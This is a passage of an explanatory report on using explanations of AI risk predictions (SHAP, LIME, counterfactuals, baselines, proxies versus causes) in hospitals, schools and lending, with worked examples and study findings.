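# Using explanations of AI predictions to manage risk and intervene early

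## Risk predictions, explanations and the decisions they inform

Predictive AI systems estimate how likely an event is for a particular person, company or machine, so that people can act beforehand. Hospitals use them to predict sepsis and unplanned readmissions, schools to identify pupils who may drop out, lenders to estimate the risk of default, and factories to detect failing machines. In 2024, about seven in ten American hospitals reported using predictive AI in their electronic record systems. Many predictive systems also output an explanation of what each prediction depended on, or of what would have changed it. Researchers call the field that develops methods for producing these explanations explainable AI, or XAI. The explanations may help a nurse decide what to do for a patient and may help a hospital discover that its model is wrong.

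### Scores, thresholds and alerts

A risk model takes in a list of facts about a case and puts out a number. For a patient leaving hospital, the facts (developers call them inputs, features or predictors) might be age, diagnosis and length of stay. Developers fit the model to past cases whose outcomes they know. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 when the event happens. The true risk of a case with inputs x is then

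R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

and the model's estimate of that probability is the risk score. If the model is well calibrated, about 34 of every 100 patients with scores near 34% will go on to have the event. Which 34 remains unknown.

An organisation usually turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold t and flagging every case whose score exceeds it. An alert is the notice staff receive about a flagged case. Liu and colleagues point out that the threshold may come from a budget, or from weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of missed cases. It need not mark a natural boundary between safe and unsafe.

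The choice of risk threshold can depend on practical concerns. *Supporting long-term condition management* (Burns, Cushing and colleagues, 2024) describes a model used in Glasgow to predict the 12-month risk of death for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. The team compared thresholds of 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 and chose 0.25. At that threshold, clinicians could manage the number of patients to review, and the share of deaths the model predicted differed less between rich and poor districts than at higher thresholds. The model runs about once a month and doesn't sound an alarm. A score of 0.25 or higher prompts the care team to review the patient's records alongside the explanation.

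Some hospitals prefer several risk cut-offs to one. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (Po, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 21,081 discharges from a Taiwanese hospital into four risk tiers and outlines a nursing response for each.

| Tier | Risk score | Readmitted within 30 days | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 0.1256 | 6.5% | Standard education, routine follow-up |
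| Moderate | 0.1256 to 0.3014 | 18.5% | Nurse follow-up, medication check |
| High | 0.3014 to 0.7746 | 47.3% | Case-management review |
| Very high | 0.7746 and above | 81.1% | Review by several professions together |

The tiers separate patients well. But Po and colleagues set the cut-offs using percentiles of the previous year's scores, to plan workload, and no patient received care based on them. Being in the 81% group is not evidence that an intensive review would keep a patient at home.

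### What a nurse could do with an attribution

Take an invented case. A hospital readmits 15% of its patients within 30 days, and its model gives a patient who is about to go home a score of 34%. The most common kind of explanation, an attribution, gives each input a signed share of the difference:

15% (average) + 11 (earlier admissions) + 5 (a missed follow-up) + 3 (number of medicines) = 34%

The 15% is the baseline, the prediction that the attribution uses as its point of comparison. The usual software for this kind of calculation is SHAP, which computes an input's Shapley value by averaging how much the prediction changes when that input is revealed, over all the orders in which the inputs can be revealed.

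The 11 points for earlier admissions are the largest item, and the nurse can't change those admissions. But she can read the notes from them, which may show something a count leaves out, such as that the patient came back each time after running out of a heart drug.

The missed follow-up seems the obvious factor to act on. The nurse can telephone, ask what went wrong, book another appointment and arrange transport. The 5 points measure how far the missed visit raised the score, but a new visit might lower the patient's real risk by more, by less or not at all. A patient who stayed away because of confusion or exhaustion will need more help than a new appointment.

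A pharmacist can check the patient's list of medicines for duplicates and bad combinations. This may well be the most useful thing anyone does that afternoon, even though the number of medicines is the smallest of the three items. But removing a needed drug would lower the score while making the patient worse, because the number of medicines is partly a proxy for how ill the patient is.

Ranking inputs by the size of their attributions is a poor guide to what to do first, and attributions don't show whether changing an input would change the outcome, which is a causal question. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly warn in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, their primer for clinical researchers, that explanations describe associations the model has learned. But *Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors across short-, medium-, and long-term horizons*, a 2026 study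 of people with type 2 diabetes, recommends choosing care from individual attributions, with anti-inflammatory or metabolic treatment where inflammation contributes most to the score and home visits where social support does. Its evidence comes from a retrospective cohort at one centre, which is weak support for a treatment plan.

### Other kinds of explanation

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have moved the prediction across the threshold. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, gives the example of a loan applicant whom a bank refused with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted with £45,000. For the patient above, if the threshold is 30%, the counterfactual might be that the score would have been 28% if the patient had kept the appointment. That is a drop of 6 points, while the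 attribution gave 5. Both can be right because the attribution measures from the average patient, and if one patient in six misses the follow-up, the average already includes 1 of the 6 points. One prediction can also have many valid counterfactuals, which may contradict each other, as *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) notes.

A rule has an if-then form, such as "if a patient has had three or more admissions in the past year and missed a follow-up, then the risk is high." In the strict sense, every case that meets the conditions must get the same prediction. Looser versions, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) includes in its taxonomy, require this only with high probability.

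Explanations by example point to past cases, either patients who resemble the current one or the training cases that most influenced the prediction. A clinician can then look up what happened to those patients.

In a different approach, researchers measure a neural network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and look for signs that a certain concept or tendency is active. It is of most interest for language models, because their input is free text, not a short list of columns that a score can be divided among.

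Any of these can be local, meaning it concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, for example by ranking the inputs by their influence across thousands of patients. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that customers mostly want local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators need global ones. Neither kind can replace the other. Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that an input with little influence on average may be decisive for a small subgroup, and a nurse caring for a patient in that subgroup would not learn this from the ranking.

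### Readable models and black boxes

Some models need no separate explanation because people can read them. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) works through PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk with 12 predictors and three interaction terms. The contributions of these terms add up on a logarithmic scale, and a fixed formula converts the total into a risk. Each additional year of age multiplies the hazard, the rate at which events occur, by about 1.07 to 1.08. Interactions aside, ten more years roughly double the hazard (1.07 to the tenth power is 1.97). A doctor can check this with a calculator and decide whether the effect is believable.

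A black box, by contrast, may consist of hundreds of decision trees or millions of network weights, and nobody can follow a case through it by eye. Developers explain it afterwards, often by varying the inputs and seeing how the output changes. The explanation method involves choices of its own. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran two methods on one patient and one heart-disease model. SHAP gave the patient's type of chest pain the largest downward contribution, −0.15. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around a single case, gave chest pain only −0.02 and made the absence of angina during exercise the main reason, at −0.13. The results differ because the two methods define a contribution differently, not because either has a bug. A doctor who saw only one of the charts would get a different explanation of the same prediction depending on which chart it was.

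The usual reason for accepting a black box is accuracy, and the Glasgow team chose one because it performed better. Bowden, Cummins and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Financial Risk Management*, call the trade-off between performance and explainability inevitable, which seems too strong. Po and colleagues compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with logistic regression, a readable model. The forest scored 0.816 and the regression 0.806 on the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random readmitted patient above one who was not readmitted. The gap was wider, 0.593 against 0.541, on a measure that rewards finding readmissions without many false alarms. Whether the gain justifies a black box depends on the ward, but a hospital can measure it on its own data before giving up a model that its staff can read.

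### Outcome risk and model risk

So far, "risk" has meant outcome risk, which is the risk of the predicted event (readmission, death or default). An explanation can help reduce outcome risk if it leads staff to something they can usefully check or change.

Model risk is the risk that the AI system itself causes harm because it is wrong, biased or misused. The term comes from banking, where the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other American regulators, defines it by the adverse financial consequences that models may have. In a hospital or a school, the harm goes beyond money. The guidance adds that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high model risk if people misapply it. For example, a hospital would face high model risk if it used an accurate readmission score alone to decide who goes to a nursing home.

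The Glasgow team found a simpler error while developing a second model, which predicted readmission within 90 days. A global explanation linked longer hospital stays with a lower risk of readmission, which the clinicians thought was odd. The data scientists found that they had counted the 90 days from admission instead of discharge, so a patient still in hospital on day 90 could not count as readmitted. They corrected the window. Burns and colleagues think the mistake might have gone unnoticed without the explanation, and the model could then have missed a group of patients at high risk.

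In the Taiwanese study, a global ranking of features revealed a weakness that good accuracy figures had hidden. A single indicator, for planned admissions or discharges, made up 62.5% of the forest's total importance, and 74% of the patients in that category returned within 30 days. The model may therefore have been largely identifying patients whose return was already scheduled, leaving a nurse nothing to prevent. When Po and colleagues removed those cases and refitted the model, the AUROC fell from 0.816 to 0.726.

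An explanation that is useless for one purpose can still be useful for the other. If the invented patient's largest item had been "discharged on a Tuesday, 11 points", the nurse could not have acted on it, but the hospital's data team would have had good reason to examine the model closely.

### From prediction to result

Using a risk prediction to improve an outcome takes five steps: predicting the risk, explaining the prediction, choosing an action, taking it and measuring the result. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

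The prediction may be poor. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed hospital warning system. In that evaluation, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

An explanation may be wrong even when the prediction is good. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that explanations may not match the model's actual decision, may change drastically after a small change in the data, or may be plausible but misleading.

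Po and colleagues stress that a model can rank patients correctly without identifying which intervention, if any, would lower their risk. Staff may therefore choose an action that does not help.

A prediction may never lead to action. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot that gave randomly selected caseworkers a tool suggesting the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it.

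Measurement can also go wrong, often by overstating a programme's benefit. Po and colleagues report on 43 patients in a remote monitoring programme, whose readmissions fell from an average of 0.58 in the three months before enrolment to 0.28 in the three months after. But people tend to enter such programmes after a bad spell, and many would have improved anyway. Po and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not separate the programme's effect from that recovery, and they treat the figures as exploratory.

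Studies with stronger designs have had mixed results. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested weak effects or none, according to Liu and colleagues, while a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. In hospitals, the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* summarises a study by Romero-Brufau and colleagues, which used similar hospitals for comparison and found that readmissions fell after one hospital introduced an AI tool. Both favourable studies tested prediction, staff time and follow-up together, so neither shows how much explanations contributed.

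## How attribution methods divide a risk score among its inputs

In the invented readmission case, the attribution divided 19 points of extra risk among earlier admissions, a missed follow-up and the number of medicines. The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand, but developers have to make several choices first, and a different choice can change which input gets the largest share for the same patient.

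### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way of sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a risk model the players are the inputs, and the amount to share is the gap between the baseline and the patient's score. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum (Σ) runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group. The model has d inputs, and |S| of them are in S. The term v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added, so the right-hand bracket is the change in the prediction when i is added. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.

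The fraction on the left is a weight. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain it in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, by imagining that someone reveals the inputs one at a time in random order. The weight is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i, so the weighted sum is the average over all orders.

A model with two inputs, A and B, might predict a risk of 10% when neither is known, 20% when only A is known, 14% when only B is known, and 34% when both are known. The inputs can be added in two orders, A first or B first, each with a weight of one half.

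| Order | Points A adds | Points B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 | 34 − 20 = 14 |
| B, then A | 34 − 14 = 20 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 15 | 9 |

A receives 15 points and B receives 9, which together make up the 24-point rise from 10% to 34%.

A alone adds 10 points and B alone adds 4. The remaining 10 appear only when the two occur together, and the Shapley value splits them evenly. A chart with a bar of 15 for A and a bar of 9 for B doesn't show this. A reader might expect the prediction to fall by 15 points without A, but it would fall by 20, to the 14% predicted with B alone.

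Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the result gets nothing, and the shares from two games add up when the games are combined. Writers on explainable AI often cite the proof as a reason to trust SHAP. But the proof applies only after someone has chosen v, and it provides no basis for that choice. Sarpong and Commey say the choice of v is often the most consequential one in the whole procedure.

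Evaluating every possible group of inputs is often impractical, because a model with 20 inputs has more than a million of them. Software therefore usually samples some of the orders in which inputs can be added or, for decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to speed up the calculation. Sampling adds some noise, so two runs on the same patient can differ slightly.

### Compared with whom?

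The baseline is v of the empty group, the prediction before anything about the patient is known. In the example it was 10%, the average over all patients. If the hospital instead compares the patient only with others who have A, the baseline becomes 20%. The score is still 34%, and B gets all 14 points of the difference because the patient doesn't differ from the comparison group in A. A's share falls from 15 points to zero, although the patient and the model are the same.

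Both attributions are correct. One explains why this patient is at higher risk than the average patient, and the other explains why the patient is at higher risk than other people with A. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example with a model that multiplies two inputs. Under one baseline the inputs split the credit evenly, and under another a single input gets all of it. They also cite work on a related method in which the attributions for most inputs changed sign between two common baselines.

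### Filling in what is not yet known

A model can't run with an input missing, so to work out the prediction "with A alone", the software has to fill in B. It usually tries many values for B and averages the resulting predictions. There are two main ways to pick those values.

The interventional method draws B from all patients, whatever their value of A. The conditional method draws B from patients who resemble this one in A, so that B takes the values that usually accompany it. If f is the model, x the patient's own values, X the values of a randomly drawn patient and E an average, the two definitions are

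interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

They always agree when the inputs are independent, but inputs from hospital data seldom are. For example, patients with many admissions also tend to have many medicines and diagnoses.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with two yes-or-no inputs that always match. The model uses only the first. In terms of risk, it predicts 100% when the first input is "yes" and 0% when it is "no". Half of all patients have a "yes", so the average prediction is 50%, and a "yes" patient's score is 50 points above average. Those 50 points are divided between the two inputs.

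Under the conditional method, knowing the second input also reveals the value of the first. Revealing the second input adds 50 points if it comes first and none if it comes last. Its average is 25 points, so it gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. Under the interventional method, revealing the second input never changes the score, so it gets zero and the first input gets all 50 points.

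Weaker correlations move credit by smaller amounts. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses a model that adds three inputs with weights of 1, 2 and 3. When each input is one unit above its average, the interventional shares are 1, 2 and 3, however the inputs are correlated. If the second and third inputs have a correlation of r, their conditional shares are 2 + r/2 and 3 − r/2. At a correlation of 0.8, these shares are 2.4 and 2.6, so the two inputs are nearly tied.

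In both examples, the pair's combined share stays the same (50 points in one, 5 units in the other) and only the split between the two inputs changes. Adding the shares of correlated inputs, such as number of admissions and days spent in hospital, often gives a more stable figure than ranking them separately.

#### The case for each method

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional method because they think an attribution should describe what the model computes. The inputs cause the output in the sense that the model calculates the output from them, so it is reasonable to ask how the output changes when someone sets one input and leaves the rest alone. This "intervention" changes a number given to the model without changing anything about the patient.

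Chen and colleagues tested the idea on loans. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, then set the top inputs to their averages one after another, up to ten. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. That ranking is the right one for an applicant who wants to know which inputs raised their predicted risk. But the test favours it, because the model was linear, and in a linear model the interventional value of an input is exactly the change that comes from setting it to its average.

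The main objection is that freely mixing values from different records produces impossible patients. The software may combine "no admissions in the past year" from one record with "last discharged ten days ago" from another. The training data included no such patient, so the model's prediction may be nonsense, but it still counts toward the average. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, cites several studies showing that this can inflate the apparent importance of correlated inputs.

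The conditional method avoids combinations of inputs that no real patient could have, and it suits people who are more interested in the world than in one model. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because conditional values still gave some credit to the genes the lasso had dropped.

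Conditional values can also help with audits. Chen and colleagues built a model of five-year mortality from survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with the inputs the model did use. A lender that had removed a protected characteristic from its model could look for the same pattern, although Chen and colleagues point out that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find inputs that stand in for the characteristic.

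The dispute isn't settled. Gnasso, who works on the conditional method, thinks it would be wrong to call it the only defensible method and that the two methods estimate different things. Recent releases of the widely used SHAP tools for decision trees default to the interventional method. That is probably the better default for a hospital checking its own model, because the conditional method can credit a field the model doesn't use, and the data team would then look for problems in the wrong place. Conditional values may give a nurse useful leads, provided she knows that the model may not have used the top-ranked input.

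### LIME and the shape of the curve

LIME, the other method in the earlier heart-disease example, instead makes many altered copies of the patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They depend on how far the copies may stray from the original and how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and someone has to choose both.

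LIME and SHAP can disagree when a risk score does not change at a constant rate with an input. Suppose the score rises steeply over the first few admissions and then levels off. For a patient with many admissions, the Shapley value for admissions will be large if the baseline is a patient with none, because the admissions raise the score a lot from that baseline. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood will give admissions almost no weight, because one more or one fewer would hardly change this patient's score.

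Sarpong and Commey work through a curve of this kind, 1 − e^(−5x). It rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. The rise accounts for how the score got this high, and the slope shows what a small change would do now.

Disagreements like this are common. Sarpong and Commey report a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A value of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones.)

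### A course with two lists of priorities

Conflicting rankings matter most when there is little help to give out. Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, studied a data structures course at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, where one instructor and two teaching assistants offered nine hours of support a week. Their data covered 244 students over four semesters, with 42 scores per student from homework, lab exercises, online activities and two exams. They trained a neural network to predict, after each new score, whether the student would finish with at least a C.

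The model predicted well on the last semester, which the team had kept aside for testing. That semester, 24 of 67 students finished below a C. After 24 of the 42 scores were in, the model flagged 19 of these students and only one who went on to pass.

The team then explained the predictions in two ways. Gradient SHAP, a version of the Shapley method for neural networks, ranked the scores by how much they contributed to the prediction. DiCE, which generates several counterfactuals for each student, ranked the scores by how often changing them helped to flip the prediction.

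The two methods' rankings diverged over the term, and by the end almost no score held the same position in both. Exact matches are a weak measure of agreement, since two random orderings of 42 items match in only one place on average, and some decline was inevitable as the list grew. The rank correlation is more informative, and it fell to about 0.2. More data didn't bring the methods closer together, even though each method's own list of top scores became more stable.

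Across the whole class, though, both methods ranked Homework 1 to 4 and Homework 6 among the most influential scores. All 14 homework assignments counted equally towards the grade, so their influence reflects something beyond the marking scheme. These results are hard to act on because a student flagged after the 24th score is in week 9 and handed in all five assignments weeks ago. The instructor could go back over the material, such as linked lists and iterators, but neither method shows that this would help.

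For an individual student, Lu and colleagues suggest starting with the scores that both methods pick out. If there are none, the instructor chooses between the SHAP list, which shows what produced the prediction, and the DiCE list, which shows changes that would reverse it. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest cases to the instructor's judgement, and no instructor has yet tried it on students. Lu and colleagues stress that agreement between the methods isn't evidence of cause. Both methods examine the same model and the same correlated scores, so both can be wrong for the same reason.

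### Plots and explanation cards

Analysts often plot an input's Shapley values for many patients to learn more than a single value shows. A plot for age has age along the bottom and the Shapley value of age up the side, with one dot per patient. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes how such plots can mislead.

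In a hypothetical example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and the Shapley value for age is −0.22. This value is on the model's raw scale, where a positive total means "sick", so it doesn't mean 22 percentage points. The doctor may assume that similar patients of about that age have similar values. If a plot shows that 53-year-olds have values around zero, the doctor may then conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that predicted risk rises with age in general.

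None of this is guaranteed. In one model that Günther and colleagues trained, the patient's closest neighbours had both positive and negative values at almost the same age. In another, the dots sloped neatly upward, but raising the patient's age while keeping everything else fixed lowered the prediction.

An invented model with two inputs, age and chest pain on exercise, shows how that can happen. Ten more years of age add 3 points of risk for the three quarters of patients without chest pain and subtract 1 point for the rest, so they add 2 points on average. The Shapley value of age averages the effect of revealing age before chest pain, which reflects the population average, and the effect of revealing it afterward, which reflects the patient's own group. For a patient with chest pain, ten more years therefore raise the Shapley value of age by half a point, (2 − 1) / 2, even though the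 score falls by a whole point. The Shapley value of chest pain falls by 1.5 points to make up the difference, but the plot for age doesn't show this.

The problem disappears when the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of terms that each depend on one input. The Shapley value of age then depends on age alone, and the plot shows exactly how the prediction changes with age. The plots are therefore most reliable for additive models, where people need them least because they could read the terms directly.

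Complex models may still be roughly additive among similar patients. Günther and colleagues measure this by how much an input's Shapley value varies among patients with the same value of that input. If this variance averages at most ε for each of d inputs, an additive model can match the original among those patients with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten inputs the limit is 100ε, so the guarantee is useful only if the variance is very small.

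They propose that whoever supplies the explanation should do this checking and print the result on an explanation card. The sample card for the doctor gives the patient's score, 0.565, with a note that positive scores mean "sick". It also describes the group of patients the explanation applies to: men aged 29 to 62, with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160, and so on for the other inputs. Below that is the plot for age, with two dotted lines that mark the largest and smallest change in the prediction when the team varied age for the patients in the group. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as showing how age affects the prediction. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning that the plot doesn't show this.

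Günther and colleagues also made a card to explain a refused loan to the applicant. Like an ordinary counterfactual, it states that savings of 100 Deutschmarks (the data are old) would lead to approval. It adds that any larger sum would also lead to approval as long as the applicant opens no checking account, and that a change of job or in the number of dependants might undo the approval.

The loan card seems ready to use. The medical card takes more effort to interpret, and its group of "similar patients" is loosely defined, ranging from 29 to 62. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so nobody knows yet whether doctors who see the card make fewer mistakes.

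### Checks before anyone acts on an attribution

A hospital can test for most of these weaknesses before it shows attributions to staff. The simplest check is to change a patient's inputs by amounts that shouldn't matter, such as a few weeks of age or a blood pressure difference within the cuff's margin of error, and recalculate the attribution. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure for this called max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution for any change in the inputs up to a chosen size. If the top items change order, staff shouldn't see them ranked. The data team should also check whether the score itself jumps, because the shares add up to the score, so at least one of them must change when it does.

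The next check is to retrain the model, on a resampled set of patients or with slightly different settings, and see whether the same inputs come out on top. The ranking often changes when inputs are correlated. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso in their gene experiment with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated inputs, the interventional values spread out as well. In the Wisconsin study, Lu and colleagues trained 20 candidate networks but explained only the one they kept, so we don't know whether the five homework assignments would still come out on top in a different network.

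Comparing two methods is useful if they share a baseline and a rule for filling in unknown inputs. Otherwise, they may disagree only because they measure different things. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) suggest asking what a zero would mean under each method. It could mean that the model ignores the input, that the input adds nothing to the other inputs, or that changing the input in the world would have no effect. They also warn that a result can be perfectly stable and still measure the wrong one of these, and that retraining will not reveal the error.

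Finally, the chart should include its baseline, its fill-in rule and its scale. "Compared with all patients discharged last year, in percentage points" takes one line. The hospital should also know how far each input's points move when it retrains the model. If the patient's 5 points for a missed follow-up and 3 for the number of medicines typically move by 2 or 3, the chart should show the two inputs as equal, and the nurse can start with whichever is quicker to check.

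## Predictors, causes and factors that can be changed

Suppose the hospital's data team has retrained the readmission model several times, and the 5 points for the missed follow-up hold steady. The nurse wants to book a new appointment because of them. Her reasoning has five premises:

1. The attribution correctly reports what the model used.
2. That input affects the outcome.
3. Someone can change the input.
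4. The available action changes it enough to lower the risk.
5. There is time for the action to work.

Retraining the model affects only the first premise, and the last depends on the lead time, the interval between a warning and the event. The data team can't find out by studying the model whether a missed visit leads to readmission, whether anyone can get the patient to a new visit, or whether that would help enough. The answers depend on the patient and the hospital.

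Predictors, proxies, causes and changeable factors all look alike on an attribution chart. A predictor is any input that helps the model estimate the risk. A proxy is a predictor that works because it is correlated with something the model doesn't include, as the number of medicines a patient takes is correlated with how ill they are. A cause is an input that would change the chance of the outcome if it were altered, and a changeable factor is a cause that someone can alter in time.

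### Asthma and the pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average.

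Asthma predicted survival in the data because patients with asthma tended to get intensive care, which wasn't among the model's 46 inputs. A hospital that relied on this pattern would have sent these patients home without the care that kept them alive.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, don't report the asthma rule, but they recognise the general problem, pointing out that their data covered only patients in hospital. Anyone who uses such a model to choose home treatment has to assume that patients who do well in hospital would do as well at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the same 14,199 patients and called for careful validation of predictions about home treatment, preferably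 through randomised trials.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression, because the networks had surely learned the asthma pattern too and nobody could tell what else they had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to the data, a sum of curves for single inputs and pairs of inputs. It showed the asthma pattern again and two more that the first project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care.

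They suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Either is better than leaving the term unchanged. But the data include no asthma patients treated at home, so an expert who redraws the term has to guess how much risk to add.

The intensive-care explanation is a clinical judgement. AAAS's conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that doctors thought the pattern was probably true. It also gives another possible reason for the pattern, which is that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. If early arrival saved many of them, a campaign to bring other patients in sooner might help as well.

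Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to withhold that care needs to know how patients would fare without it.

Proxies also turn up in readmission models. Caruana and colleagues describe a patient with a predicted readmission risk of about 93%. The six largest contributions to that prediction all came from drugs, including two chemotherapy drugs and ondansetron, which treats the nausea chemotherapy causes. Together the six multiplied the predicted odds of readmission by more than four. The doses suggest a cancer that isn't responding well to aggressive treatment.

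### A large breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

A proxy is at least associated with the outcome. An input can also get a large share of a prediction when it has no connection with the outcome at all. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show this with an invented test for diabetes, in which patients eat breakfast although the doctor has told them not to. The blood glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

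where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 for anyone else. Breakfasts average 60 grams of carbohydrate, and 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. This one has only two arrows, from breakfast to glucose and from diabetes to glucose. Glucose is therefore a collider, a variable that two arrows point to.

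The formula gives the probability of diabetes for any combination of reading and breakfast. For a reading of 130:

| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| 30 g | 97% |
| 60 g | 21% |
| 90 g | 0.2% |

A large breakfast accounts for the high reading, so diabetes isn't needed to explain it. An accurate model will learn this and predict better as a result. For the patient who ate 90 grams of carbohydrate, the conditional method subtracts 9 points for breakfast and 6 for glucose from the 15% baseline, which leaves 0.2%. Glucose lowers the score because 130 is not far above 121, the average for a healthy person after such a meal. But someone reading the chart might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. The interventional method also gives this breakfast a negative share, because the score falls when carbohydrate goes up and glucose stays the same.

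In Martin and Haufe's other invented example, a real cause of diabetes gets the wrong sign. This time the patients have fasted, and the inputs are glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). BMI affects diabetes and both sugar measurements, diabetes affects both measurements, and average sugar affects glucose. By the example's formula, the chance of diabetes is 12% at a BMI of 25 and 27% at a BMI of 35. Yet the Shapley values for a high BMI are mostly negative.

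The reason is the same as with breakfast. Once a sugar reading is known, a high BMI partly accounts for it and makes diabetes a less likely explanation. Revealing BMI before either reading raises the predicted risk, but this happens in only a third of the orders being averaged. A patient who took the chart at face value might think it was better not to lose weight.

Glucose is a strong predictor of diabetes in both examples, but it isn't a cause in either, because neither graph has an arrow from glucose to diabetes. In these graphs, a drug that lowered the glucose reading would improve the score, but the patient would still have diabetes.

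### Causes out of reach and actions that fall short

Some inputs, such as age, plausibly affect the outcome, but nobody can change them. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, being over 85 instead of under 50 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8. But age may act partly through things that people can change. The predicted risk jumps at about 86, and one explanation the paper considers is that staff treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it. If so, the hospital could change its practice. Caruana and colleagues also say that the jump may be an artefact of the model, so the first step would be to check whether it appears in other data.

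An action can also be too small to lower the predicted risk much. In the BMI example, the attribution compares the patient's BMI with the average, 25. Getting from 35 to 33 takes real effort, but it lowers the formula's predicted risk only from 27% to 23%. Getting to 25 would lower it to 12%.

Many actions work only some of the time. Suppose that keeping a follow-up appointment lowers the true risk of readmission by 4 percentage points, and that a telephone call gets one in four patients to attend when they would otherwise have stayed away. The average benefit of a call is then 1 point, however much of the predicted risk the explanation attributes to missed appointments. The call may still be worthwhile, since it takes little of a nurse's time.

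Chance also affects outcomes. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of a student whose exam result depends partly on their state of mind that day, so the same preparation can end in a pass or a fail. One action can also change several inputs. A borrower who moves to a better-paid job raises their income but resets their years with their employer to zero, which may count against them in the model's prediction.

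### What the loan experiment measured

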